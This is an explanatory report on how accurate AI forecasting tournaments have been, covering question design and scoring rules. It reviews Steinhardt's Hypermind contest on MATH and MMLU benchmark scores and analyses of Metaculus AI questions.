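# How accurate AI forecasting tournaments are on near-term milestones and on long-range questions

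## How a forecasting tournament works and how its forecasts are scored

In a forecasting tournament, people assign probabilities to future events and receive scores after the outcomes are decided under rules written in advance. The political scientist Philip Tetlock did much to establish the method. For his 2005 book on expert political judgment, he asked specialists to forecast elections, borders and economies up to 25 years ahead, and his later Good Judgment Project ran a tournament on world affairs over several years. Since 2019, organisers have used the same method for artificial intelligence. They ask what the best system will score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems), whether an AI will win an olympiad medal, how much revenue a company will report, and when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The definition of AGI varies from question to question.

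Forecasts about next year can usually be checked soon, but forecasts about the 2040s can't be checked yet, and many of the larger decisions about AI depend on them. It therefore matters how far a good record over one to three years is evidence of accuracy over decades, which depends first on what the scores measure.

### One question from start to finish

Matthew Barnett's *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021) is an example of a forecasting question. It opened on 13 December 2021 on Metaculus, a website where thousands of people forecast for a public track record and occasional prize money. Forecasters had to predict the best AI accuracy by 2025 on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems.

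A question's wording has to mean the same thing to two careful readers, both before and after the event. Metaculus compares the resolution criteria (the rules for the official decision, or resolution) to a legal contract. On benchmark questions, the difficulty is in the mundane details. *What will be a model's highest score as of 18 December 2026* (2026), from GJ Open, a public forecasting site that grew out of Tetlock's project, is about Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 questions in over 100 subjects. It specified the dashboard that would supply the score, the time the score would be read (about 5 p.m. Eastern time on 18 December 2026), the score to beat at the start (38.3%, by Google's Gemini 3 Pro) and seven answer ranges from "less than 40%" to "75% or more". GJ Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize*, about a contest on another benchmark,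 also had rules for a disqualified entry, a postponed deadline and a tie, which the model with the lower cost per task would win.

On Metaculus, moderators then review the draft. Under the site's *Question writing and submission guidelines*, staff reject any question that would take more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the work. This rule is sensible, but it favours AI questions about things with a leaderboard, because anyone can look up a benchmark score in a minute, whereas deciding whether AI has "transformed" scientific research could take weeks.

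Once a question opens, forecasters answer with a single probability if it is a yes/no question, or a probability distribution if it is a numerical question like Barnett's. They build the distribution from up to five bell-shaped curves, adjusting the position, width and weight of each. A forecast stands until the forecaster changes or withdraws it. Metaculus hides the crowd's forecast at the start, partly to keep the earliest entries from anchoring everyone else and partly to stop people from getting a decent score by copying.

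The site then combines the individual forecasts into an aggregate. Metaculus takes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, and GJ Open plots the mean of the most recent 40% of forecasts. In a Metaculus example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the aggregate is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, it drops to 50%. An aggregate tends to be more accurate than most of the people in it because errors in opposite directions cancel. Errors in the same direction don't cancel, and they are a risk in AI forecasting because most forecasters read the same announcements. More complex weighting may add little. On all questions that resolved in 2021, a Metaculus model that weighted users by past accuracy had an average Brier score (lower is better; formula below) of 0.107, against 0.108 for the plain crowd median.

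Barnett's question closed on 1 January 2025 with 75 forecasters, and Metaculus resolved it at 94.8%. The crowd's last median was 95%, with half of its probability between about 93% and 97%. The median was this close mostly because published results had nearly revealed the answer by the last day of 2024. Judging what people foresaw in December 2021 requires looking up the forecast they made that month.

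Metaculus excludes two kinds of question from scoring. It resolves a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish the facts, and annuls it when the facts are clear but the wording didn't cover them, for instance because a data source changed its method. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, GJ Open may also void a question, and by default it uses the first published figure when data are later revised. Metaculus says that good questions are harder to write the further ahead they look, so long-range questions are probably excluded more often.

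### Who forecasts, and what accuracy earns them

News coverage uses the term "expert forecasts" for several exercises that differ in who answers and in what those people gain from being right.

| Exercise | Who takes part | What accuracy brings |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tournament | Volunteers or recruits, all facing one list of questions | Rank, and often prize money |
| Open platform | Anyone who signs up, on questions of their own choosing | A public track record |
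| Expert panel | People whom the organisers pick for knowledge of the subject or for past accuracy, often over several rounds | Usually a fee for taking part, sometimes a bonus for accuracy |
| One-off survey | Researchers who answer an invitation once | Usually nothing |
| Prediction market | Traders in shares that pay out if the event happens | Profit, in real or play money |

Real exercises can fit more than one of these categories. Metaculus runs prize tournaments on an open platform, and a panel that publishes its questions and scores its members is effectively a tournament. Among participants, a superforecaster is someone with a record of top accuracy in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. A domain expert is someone organisers recruit for knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record.

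Rewards for accurate forecasts weaken as the resolution date gets further away. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed past long-range forecasting exercises for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and found that in many of them nobody seems to have had a concrete plan to check the answers. As far as he could tell, the organisers and funders of even the best-known exercises never checked them. Paying forecasters through trading profits also discourages forecasts on long-term questions, according to the Alignment Forum's overview *Scoring Rules*. A trader who bets correctly on an outcome in 2045 still has money locked up until then.

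### Calibration and three scores

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster says "70%" on ten occasions and the event follows on seven of them, the forecaster is calibrated at 70%. To get one number, an analyst sorts the forecasts into groups by stated probability and computes

calibration error = Σ (nₖ/N) × (pₖ − fₖ)²

where group k holds nₖ of the N forecasts, pₖ is the probability stated in that group and fₖ is the share of its events that happened. Say a forecaster gives 80% to ten events, of which six happen, and 30% to ten others, of which three happen. The error is ½ × 0.2² + ½ × 0² = 0.02. Tetlock used a measure of this type, and as Muehlhauser relays it, a value of 0.01 means an average gap of about 10 percentage points.

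Calibration alone is a weak test, because anyone can be perfectly calibrated on coin flips by saying 50% every time. Forecasters also need to tell likely events from unlikely ones, and the scores below measure both abilities.

The **Brier score** for a yes/no question is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores are averaged over questions, and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Published figures aren't always directly comparable, because GJ Open adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no". Its scores therefore run from 0 to 2, and the same 70% forecast scores 0.18 if the event happens. A constant 50% forecast scores 0.25 in the ordinary version and 0.5 in GJ Open's.

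The **log score** is ln(p), the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, and the maximum is 0. A 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly at the extremes. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. The 99.9% forecast scores 0.009 higher if the event happens and 2.3 lower if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave 0% to something that then happened would score minus infinity, so Metaculus only accepts forecasts from 0.1% to 99.9%. On numerical questions, the score uses the probability density at the true value instead of p.

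**CRPS.** The continuous ranked probability score extends the Brier score to numerical questions. Let F(x) be the forecaster's probability that the result will be x or less, and rescale the question's range to run from 0 to 1. Then

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{result ≤ x})² dx

where 1{result ≤ x} equals 1 if the result was x or less and 0 otherwise. Take a forecaster who spreads belief evenly over benchmark scores from 40% to 80%, and a result of 70%. At the threshold of 50%, F is 0.25 and the truth is 0, so the squared error is 0.0625. At 60% it is 0.25. At 75%, F is 0.875 and the truth is 1, which gives 0.016. The average over every threshold from 0 to 100% comes to 0.058. A forecaster with no idea at all, who spread belief evenly over the whole range, would have got 0.123.

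CRPS and the log score can rate the same forecast differently. The log score depends only on the density at the exact result, so a narrow distribution that just misses scores very badly. CRPS penalizes a near miss less than a distant one. GJ Open has a special rule for ordered answer ranges, such as those in its Humanity's Last Exam question, so that near misses also score better than distant ones. Under the plain Brier score, a forecaster who favoured the range next to the right one would do no better than one who favoured the range at the far end.

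### Why honesty pays

All three scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A score equal to the probability given to whatever happened would not be proper. If the question were whether a fair die will show a six, an honest forecast of 17% would have an expected score of 0.72, but a forecast of 5% would have 0.80. Under such a score, exaggerating would raise the expected score whenever the forecaster's belief wasn't exactly 50%. With the log score, the honest 17% has an expected score of −0.45, which is better than −0.54 for 5% and −0.50 for 30%.

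For the Brier score a line of algebra settles it. If a forecaster believes the probability is b and states p, the expected score is

b(1 − p)² + (1 − b)p² = b(1 − b) + (p − b)²

Only the last term depends on p, and it is zero when p = b. A forecaster who believes an event has an 80% chance and reports 80% has an expected score of 0.16. Reporting 95% to look decisive raises the expected score to 0.1825.

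A proper scoring rule encourages forecasters to enter the probability they believe, but it doesn't settle whether they answer a question or how hard they think about it first. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* reported a complaint that users could climb Metaculus's old points ranking by forecasting on everything, because on many questions they gained points even if they were maximally wrong. Metaculus dropped points as its main score in late 2023. Scores relative to the crowd have the opposite flaw. GJ Open counts a skipped question as zero, and the *Scoring Rules* overview notes that such scoring encourages people to forecast only where they think they know more than the crowd.

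### Baselines and difficulty

In the algebra above, if b is the right probability given everything anyone could know, then b(1 − b) is the part of the score that no skill can remove. It equals 0.25 for a coin flip, 0.21 for an event at 30% and under 0.05 for an event at 5%. An average Brier score of 0.21 is therefore as good as anyone can expect on a set of 30% questions, while 0.10 is poor on a set of 5% questions. Metaculus has used this argument to defend its record on AI. The argument is fair but limited, because nobody knows b. A mediocre score might be due to hard questions or mediocre forecasters, and it's impossible to tell which from the score alone.

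Analysts compare forecasters with a baseline, a simple rule that needs no judgement. Always answering 50% earns a Brier score of 0.25, and picking probabilities at random earns 0.33 on average. Both baselines are easy to beat, especially when many questions have obvious answers, such as Muehlhauser's example of whether world population will exceed five billion in ten years' time. He recommends comparing forecasts with something like a linear extrapolation of the past trend, or a poll of broadly educated people from the same date, but says past long-range exercises rarely allow either comparison.

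For AI benchmarks, the choice of baseline can determine whether forecasters appear skilled. On GJ Open's Humanity's Last Exam question, "no change" means a final score below 40%. The crowd gave that range a 0% chance early on, so beating "no change" would prove very little. A baseline that assumes the trend continues is much harder to beat, because benchmark scores have often risen fairly steadily and extending a straight line predicts much of that rise.

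Metaculus' Baseline score is a rescaled log score that gives 0 to a flat forecast, which spreads probability evenly over the possible outcomes. On yes/no questions, a forecast of 50% gets 0, certainty in the right answer would get 100, and a forecast of 80% gets +68 if right and −132 if wrong. The maximum on numerical questions is about 183, and the average over everything the site had resolved by November 2023 was +13. The crowd scored 55.3 on Barnett's question about the MATH benchmark. It scored only 7.1 on one question in Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, a set about the same benchmark at other dates. Its median there was 76.3%, its middle half ran from 70.7% to 79.5%, and the result was 69.6%. Both scores beat a flat forecast, but the question's author chooses the range that the flat forecast covers, and including implausible values makes it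 easier to beat.

### Lead time

Lead time is the time between a forecast and its resolution. Here, a near-term question has a lead time of up to about three years, a medium-range question about three to ten years, and a long-range question more than ten. Open-ended questions, such as what year AGI will arrive, also count as long-range.

Other writers define long-range forecasts differently. Muehlhauser's essay starts long-range at ten years. The blogger niplav, in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, credits him with a three-part division into under one year, one to ten years, and over ten years. Tetlock's 2005 results use "short-term" for one to two years and "long-term" usually for three to five years, so his long-term forecasts are near-term or medium-range by this report's definitions. EA Forum's *Long-range forecasting* notes that there is no generally agreed definition. Labels should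 therefore be converted into years before results from different studies are compared.

A single question also covers many lead times. The lead time for Barnett's question was just over three years on the day it opened and a few hours at the end. Metaculus averages each forecaster's score over the whole period, weighting each forecast by how long it stood and counting zero for the time before the first one. This rewards early entry and regular updating, which suits a site that sells live forecasts. The average is less useful for research because it combines forecasts made three years ahead with updates made in the last week. A "spot" score avoids this problem by using only the forecast that stood at one chosen moment. For the MATH question, Metaculus chose 15 December 2021, two days after opening, which gives a lead time of three years.

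### Questions that move together

Suppose a tournament asks for the best scores on four benchmarks, in mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge, at the end of the same year. One strong model could raise all four scores. Forecasters who expected slow progress would then be wrong on every question for the same reason that those who expected fast progress would look right.

Statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size. If n questions have scores with equal variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ, the variance of the average score is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With m independent questions it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

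m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Four questions correlated at 0.7 count as 4/3.1, or about 1.3 independent questions. Adding more questions with the same correlation barely helps, because the effective number of questions, m, can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation. A hundred questions correlated at 0.7 still count as only 1.4, and fifty correlated at 0.2 count as fewer than five. Adding forecasters doesn't increase m, because each question has only one outcome no matter how many people forecast it.

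The 0.7 is an illustration. Measuring the true figure would require many separate periods of AI progress, some faster than expected and some slower, and tournaments have covered only a few years. It's safer to treat a tournament on one year's benchmarks as a few observations than to treat each question as a separate observation.

Correlation between questions can also distort forecasters' incentives. Metaculus ranks tournament entrants by summed Peer scores, where a Peer score is the average gap between one person's log score and everyone else's, and it divides prize money in proportion to the square of that sum. A forecaster who always ends with a sum of 10 has the same average sum as one who ends with either 0 or 20 with equal chance, but the squares average 100 for the first and 200 for the second. Metaculus describes the scheme as essentially proper given enough independent questions,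 because luck then averages out. Luck averages out less well when the outcomes of AI questions are correlated, so an entrant who wants money has some reason to stake all their forecasts on one scenario for the year. Metaculus gives less weight to questions it judges highly correlated, which should reduce this effect.

### The wait for answers

Forecasts can be scored only once the outcomes are known, and long-range questions don't have outcomes yet. Muehlhauser describes the ideal study as a series of prospective experiments testing different methods on many long-range questions, but notes that each would take at least ten years to produce results. niplav analysed some 90,000 forecasts from two websites, with lead times from a day to ten years, and knew of no large collection of resolved forecasts with longer lead times.

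Scoring early answers while other questions are pending also biases the record toward events that happened. A question such as "Will AI do X before 2040?" can resolve "yes" on any day but "no" only in 2040. Suppose a well-calibrated crowd gives each of ten such milestones a 50% chance, and two have happened by 2026. The scored record then consists of two forecasts of 50% for events that occurred. The crowd looks too cautious about AI, and anyone who said 90% looks very accurate, although the other eight milestones may never arrive. Metaculus reduces the distortion by counting the time between an early resolution and the scheduled closing date as zero, which gives an early "yes" less weight in the average, but the "no" answers are still missing. A fair sample includes only questions whose scheduled date has passed, and leaves out those with later dates even if they have already resolved "yes".

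## Prize contests on benchmark scores, 2021 to 2025

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned a contest on AI benchmarks from Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters according to their accuracy. Open Philanthropy funded it. Entrants gave probability distributions for the highest score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. Lead times ran from about nine months to almost four years.

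Two of the benchmarks tested language models. MATH is the benchmark from Barnett's Metaculus question, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. The other two tested vision. Something Something v2 measures how well a system recognises what happens in short videos, and CIFAR-10 robust accuracy measures how often it correctly labels a small picture that someone has altered to fool it. Hypermind also asked two questions about the computing power that different countries and organisations would use.

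MATH looked like the hardest of the four benchmarks. The best published score was 6.9%, and the benchmark's creators had warned that accuracy was rising very slowly as models got larger. At least one person told Steinhardt's group that the dataset was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. Computer science students had scored between 40% and 90% on a sample of 20 problems, with only an hour and no calculator. Barnett later read through the problems and thought many were routine, so the time limit may have lowered the students' scores.

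Each question had a $5,000 prize pool divided among the four target dates, with more money for the later ones. Between 60 and 70 people took part, and Steinhardt calculated an average of $80 per person for each question, or $20 per date. The 2022 round offered $3,000 across all six questions, so the average entrant could expect about $8 per question.

It's unclear how skilled these forecasters were. Ajeya Cotra (2023), in *Language models surprised us*, calls them superforecasters, and so does Steinhardt in places. But Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a good record who entered the contest, thought the questions were open to anyone. Steinhardt later wrote that Hypermind's forecasters had not seemed especially good at AI questions, or hadn't tried hard enough.

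### What the forecasters got wrong

The table gives Hypermind's forecasts for the two dates that Steinhardt evaluated. The forecasts for 2022 were made in August and September 2021. Those for 2023 are the medians in mid-July 2022, a month before that round closed. Steinhardt's second evaluation covered only MATH and MMLU.

| Target date and benchmark | Median forecast | Result | Where the result fell |
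|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | Above the 90% interval |
| June 2022, MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | Above the 90% interval |
| June 2022, Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | Inside the 90% interval |
| June 2022, CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | Inside the 90% interval |
| June 2023, MATH | 64.1% | 69.6% | Inside the predicted range |
| June 2023, MMLU | 72.5% | 86.4% | Far above the predicted range |

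If the 2022 forecasts had been well calibrated and the four questions independent, two or more results would have fallen outside their 90% intervals about 5% of the time (1 − 0.9⁴ − 4 × 0.1 × 0.9³ = 0.052). The questions weren't independent, because a better language model tends to raise both MATH and MMLU scores. If the forecasts for those two benchmarks always missed together, the probability would be about 11%. The number of misses is therefore only modest evidence of overconfidence.

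The size of the forecasters' error on MATH is much stronger evidence. According to Cotra, they thought a score above 20% in June 2022 was extremely unlikely, but Google's Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, scored 50.3%. They had expected 21% in 2023 and 31% in 2024, and did not expect a score close to Minerva's until 2025, when their forecast was 52%, with a range of roughly 40% to 60%.

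Even the 52% forecast had surprised Steinhardt, who wrote when he first saw it that he wasn't sure his own range would have reached 50%, though he assumed the forecasters were right. Lifland also expected less progress than the crowd on MATH and MMLU, and afterwards called his MATH prediction "quite poor". Steinhardt guessed that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse still, but he had no forecasts from them to check this.

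The 2022 result depended heavily on the timing of one paper. By Cotra's account, Google published Minerva on 29 June, a day before the deadline. The best published result until then was about 7%, although the Minerva paper mentioned an unpublished one of about 20%. Had Google waited until July, the median forecast of 12.7% would have been about six points too high, and people might have concluded that forecasters overestimated AI. But the delay would hardly have helped the rest of the forecast, because Minerva's 50% in July 2022 would still have been far above the 21% that the crowd forecast for a year later.

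The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 3.8 points below the median forecast, the only one of the four results to fall short. Steinhardt found this somewhat worrying because it suggested that AI capabilities were improving faster than safety. However, a single result inside the 90% interval is weak evidence of such a trend.

### Why they missed

One explanation is that forecasters had too little history to extrapolate a trend. In August 2021, MATH was only a few months old, and the published scores came from the paper that introduced it. But having so little data was a reason to forecast a wide distribution, and there was some warning from other benchmarks that scores could rise quickly. On LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage, the best score had gone from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A reader of Steinhardt's first evaluation argued that even 80% on MATH should have had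 more than a 5% chance, while admitting that this was hindsight.

The lack of past results explains the MMLU error less well. By July 2022, forecasters had two years of MMLU results, but Hypermind's median forecast for June 2023, 72.5%, was still 14 points too low. It was even lower than the 74.2% that anyone could have calculated from published results. DeepMind's Chinchilla held the record of 67.5%, but Minerva scored 75.0% on the science and mathematics subjects, where Chinchilla scored 54.9%. Those subjects make up 19 of the 57, so a system that matched the better model in each area would score (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points above the record. Steinhardt (2022) made this calculation at the time in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023* and said that Hypermind's forecast seemed too low.

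New methods account for a good part of the jump on MATH. Minerva used chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Researchers had only started to use this technique widely in 2022. Minerva also produced many solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. Steinhardt estimated that this voting added almost 17 points. Without it, the score would have been about 33%, still well above the 20% that forecasters had thought extremely unlikely. Further training on technical text and a larger model also helped. The largest version scored 7 points higher than one about a ninth its size.

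These methods don't explain the MMLU results. Chinchilla set the 2022 record when given only a few example questions, and DeepMind had improved it mainly by training it on more data for its size. OpenAI's GPT-4 set the 2023 record with five examples per subject, without chain-of-thought prompting or any way to look things up. A forecaster could have predicted the MMLU results by expecting larger, better-trained models, without anticipating any of the new prompting methods.

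Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution could be, so some results may have fallen outside intervals that forecasters wanted to widen. Lifland complained about this in his notes on MMLU, and he later estimated a 40% chance that a wider limit would have put the 2022 MMLU result inside his 90% interval. On MATH, he hadn't reached the limit, and he was 90% sure that the result would have exceeded his 95th percentile even with a wider one.

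Steinhardt had another way to check whether the interface or the size of the prizes had distorted the forecasts. He paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record and an interest in AI, to forecast the best MATH score in 2026. They used a different tool that didn't limit how wide their forecast could be. Even with better pay, a better tool and more careful selection, the forecasters didn't anticipate the jump. Minerva's 50.3% in 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

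These results don't show that forecasters always underestimate AI progress. A comment under Lifland's *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* warned against concluding too much from MATH and MMLU because of an earlier analysis of Metaculus forecasts. According to a summary published by Open Philanthropy, that analysis of 64 resolved AI questions found weak, inconclusive evidence that the crowd had expected too much progress.

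### Comparing groups on the 2023 scores

After the first round, Steinhardt made his own forecasts. On 17 July 2022 he published distributions for MATH and MMLU scores in June 2023, based on a one-hour exercise with his research group. For MATH, extending the past rate of improvement would give 85%. He expected progress to slow after such a large jump, and 60% of the old rate would give 71%. Adding up the gains he could imagine from specific improvements also gave 71%. He then raised his median to 73%, partly because the Metaculus crowd was at 74%. His 10th and 90th percentiles were 55% and 90%. For MMLU his median was 82%, with the middle half of his distribution between 77% and 89%.

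Both results fell comfortably within these ranges. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper on checking a model's reasoning line by line, OpenAI researchers reached 69.6% on MATH, at Steinhardt's 41st percentile. GPT-4's 86.4% on MMLU was at his 66th. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, compared these forecasts with those of four other groups, and ranked them all as follows:

1. Metaculus and Steinhardt, roughly level, with Metaculus slightly ahead
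2. AI experts in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which experts and superforecasters tried to change each other's minds
3. Superforecasters in the same tournament
4. Hypermind's forecasters

Hypermind came last because of MMLU. On MATH, Steinhardt judged that Hypermind had done better than both he and Metaculus had, because its distribution was narrower and still contained the result. Hypermind's forecasters also had an extra month, and could have read his published reasoning before their round closed on 14 August. A reader who had entered the contest suggested that the platform anchored less informed people too low by displaying the current score, and wondered whether the 2023 aggregate still included forecasts from 2021 that nobody had updated. Most people must have updated their MATH forecasts, since the median had gone from 21% to 64.1%, but old forecasts might explain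 some of the error on MMLU.

The persuasion tournament's forecasts were harder to evaluate, because they were for 2024 and 2030 and Steinhardt made the comparison in August 2023. He used the Metaculus forecast for 2024 at that time as a stand-in for the truth. He took the score that each group gave as its 95th percentile and found the probability of a higher result under the Metaculus forecast. That probability would be 5% if the group's distribution matched the Metaculus one.

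| Forecasters | Chance that MATH exceeds their 95th percentile | Chance that MMLU exceeds their 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | About 25% | About 50% |
| AI experts | About 15% | About 30% |

By this measure, the experts and the superforecasters both expected too little progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The experts' median for MATH in 2024 was 80%, close to Steinhardt's forecast of 80.7%. But their 95th percentile was 95%, lower than his 97.5%. Metaculus gave only a 7% chance of a score above 97.5%. Steinhardt attributed the difference to practice at calibration, since most beginners make their intervals too narrow.

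Minerva also affected this comparison. In the tournament's first stage, around July 2022, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, barely above what Minerva had just scored. They later raised their forecasts. Steinhardt acknowledged that the experts might have looked better only because they had heard about Minerva in time. Knowing recent news is useful to a forecaster, but it is different from having a better understanding of where AI is heading.

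I'd be tempted to read the ranking as a victory for experts over generalists, but the evidence is thinner than that.

 

Steinhardt pointed out that the ranking rests on two benchmarks, and he judged the distributions by eye without calculating a log score or CRPS. Using Metaculus to grade the tournament also favours anyone who agreed with it. The groups had read each other's work. Steinhardt had adjusted towards the Metaculus median, and at least one tournament participant cited his first evaluation as a warning not to underestimate progress.

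The comparison changed Steinhardt's mind about experts. In 2022 he had thought, based on hallway conversations, that they underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. The formal predictions he had in 2023, made with some incentive to be right, were considerably better. He also suspected a selection effect, because experts who volunteer forecasts may be the ones who know most about the question. One person who had entered both the Hypermind contest and the persuasion tournament skipped the MMLU question because they had learned GPT-4's score months before the public did.

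Because Steinhardt had published his reasoning, he could also check whether he had been right for the reasons he gave. He attributed about 11 points of the MATH improvement to GPT-4 being larger, better trained and trained on more data than Minerva, and 8 points to training it on step-by-step solutions. He subtracted a point because it had seen less specialised mathematical text. He had foreseen most of these changes but had forgotten that newer models would also train on more data. He had also expected gains from a better method than majority vote for choosing among several solutions. This added about 10 points in the OpenAI paper, but the result didn't count because the researchers had trained on data that the contest's rules excluded. If the rules had allowed that data, the official answer would have been close to 80%, and Hypermind's MATH forecast would have looked much worse.

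### The 2024 and 2025 questions

It is unclear whether anyone formally scored Hypermind's forecasts for June 2024 and June 2025. Metaculus ran parallel questions on MATH. The last one closed on 29 June 2025, and the site then listed it as awaiting resolution, which was scheduled for 29 August.

The crowd's 2021 forecast for MATH was still clearly too low. Barnett's separate Metaculus question resolved at 94.8% for the end of 2024, six months before Hypermind's last target date. If that score also met the contest's rules, the crowd's forecast of 52% was at least 43 points too low, and the result was far above its range of roughly 40% to 60%. The Metaculus forecast from July 2022 was much closer. According to Steinhardt, its median for June 2025 was 88%, about 7 points below the score reached by the end of 2024. That gap is larger than it looks, because scores can't go above 100%. The best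 system got about 5% of the problems wrong, less than half the 12% that the forecast implied.

MATH has since become too easy to separate the best systems. By 2025, one had scored 97.3% on MATH-500, a set of 500 of its problems. On MMLU, GPT-4 had already come within a few points of the 89.8% that the benchmark's creators estimated for experts in each subject. In August 2023, the median Metaculus forecast for June 2024 was 90.2%. Because scores on these benchmarks can rise little further, forecasting contests have moved on to harder tests such as Humanity's Last Exam.

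## AI questions on Metaculus and on prediction markets

Steinhardt's contest covered four benchmarks, which is too few to tell whether forecasters misjudge AI progress in general. Open Philanthropy had already commissioned a broader set of forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. Hypermind ran the same questions in parallel, under a contract that Open Philanthropy put at $121,124. The questions covered benchmarks, computing hardware, the number of research papers, and economic indicators such as the stock-market value of technology companies.

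### The tournament and its prizes

In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), Metaculus explained that it wanted a dataset showing how accuracy varies with lead time. Between December 2020 and April 2021, it ran three rounds of about 30 questions each, on the short, medium and long term. It set aside $43,500 of the $50,000 prize pool for accuracy and $6,500 for essays.

The prizes gave entrants little incentive to be accurate on the questions with the longest lead times. Some of these questions, usually those more than two years out, would resolve only after Metaculus had paid the winners. Entrants had to answer them to qualify for a prize, but their accuracy on them didn't affect their rank. Metaculus still tracked the results, so a careless guess could slightly hurt an entrant's reputation.

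Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, counted 111 questions, 69 of which had resolved unambiguously by June 2023. He scored Metaculus' accuracy-weighted forecast, which also pushes the crowd's probabilities towards greater confidence. He used the forecast at the time each question closed, between four months and two years before the result. He warned that nobody else had thoroughly checked his analysis.

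### Too low on benchmarks, too high elsewhere

For each question, Prieto calculated the percentile of the crowd's forecast where the result fell, reversing the scale if a lower number meant faster progress. If the crowd had no bias, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100. Across all 69 questions, he couldn't distinguish them from an even spread, but that was because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The table sorts his questions by subject. Without bias, about half of the results in each row would fall within the middle half of the forecast, a quarter below it and a quarter above it.

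| Subject | Resolved questions | Faster progress than the middle half | Inside the middle half | Slower progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Research papers | 17 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Computing hardware | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |

Many of the benchmark errors look like anchoring on the current record. One question was about COCO, a test of how well a system locates objects in photographs. The median forecast for June 2021 was 57.4, with half of the probability between 57.3 and 57.6. A paper with a better result came out about a month after the question closed, and the final answer was 58.7. Prieto looked at the record over several years and saw no unexpected jump, but the forecasters had predicted almost no change. A record can't fall, so a forecast centred on the current one will hardly ever be too high.

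If anchoring explains the bias, the bias should be worst on questions that resolve soon, because most people allow for some progress over a longer period. The data fit this. The share of benchmark results above the middle half of the forecast fell from 7 of 11 for target dates in June 2021 to 5 of 10 for January 2022 and 3 of 11 for February 2023. For the last date, the crowd was about as likely to be too high as too low.

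These counts overstate the evidence because the 32 benchmark questions covered only 13 measures, most of them at two or three dates. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension test, the best score was 90.94% on all three dates. The median forecasts were 90.74%, 91.05% and 91.85%, so one unchanged score counted as one underestimate and two overestimates. Prieto found that the difference between benchmarks and each of the other subjects was statistically significant (p < 0.01), but his regression treated every question as an independent observation. The direction of the bias is plausible, but it is probably less statistically significant than he reported.

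The errors on hardware and economic indicators had more to do with events outside AI. In the worst miss, forecasters expected the best graphics chip to deliver about 69 points per dollar on a speed test in January 2022, but the result was 23. Prieto blamed supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners for driving up prices. Forecasters also expected Alphabet, Google's parent company, to be worth $1.84 trillion in February 2023. It was worth $1.05 trillion by the question's measure, after a bad year for the stock market.

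Forecasts of paper counts better illustrate a mistaken view of AI research. The crowd expected about 9,600 new papers on natural language processing over the year to January 2022, but researchers posted 8,066. According to Prieto's notes, forecasters had assumed that exponential growth would continue. On benchmarks they made the opposite mistake and relied too heavily on "no change".

Prieto considered, but doubted, the interpretation that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lag behind. The supercomputers in the hardware questions mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend on conference deadlines. Most of the questions also resolved before the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 or very soon after. A chip shortage and a stock-market slump are poor evidence about the practical effects of AI, so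 his doubts seem more convincing than the interpretation.

### An earlier study pointed the other way

The earlier analysis of 64 resolved Metaculus questions, *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* (Dillon, 2021), found weak signs that the crowd expected too much progress. Charles Dillon, a volunteer at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, used the crowd's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life so that late updates wouldn't inflate its measured accuracy.

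Forty-one of the questions asked whether some development would happen by a given date. The crowd's median probabilities implied that about 17 would, and 11 did. If the questions were independent and the crowd well calibrated, the chance of 11 or fewer happening would be only 2.5%. Dillon thought this figure was too low, because faster or slower progress affects many questions at once. When he repeated the calculation using the 25th percentile of forecasters' probabilities instead of the median, he got 25%.

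This problem didn't show up in the Brier score, which was 0.2027, close to the 0.2032 expected if the crowd's forecasts had been perfectly calibrated. An event that fails to happen improves the score of a forecast below 50% and worsens the score of one above it, so the effects of saying "yes" too often can cancel out in the average. The score was also worse than the 0.196 that a constant forecast of 27% would have earned, although nobody could have known in advance that 27% was the right figure.

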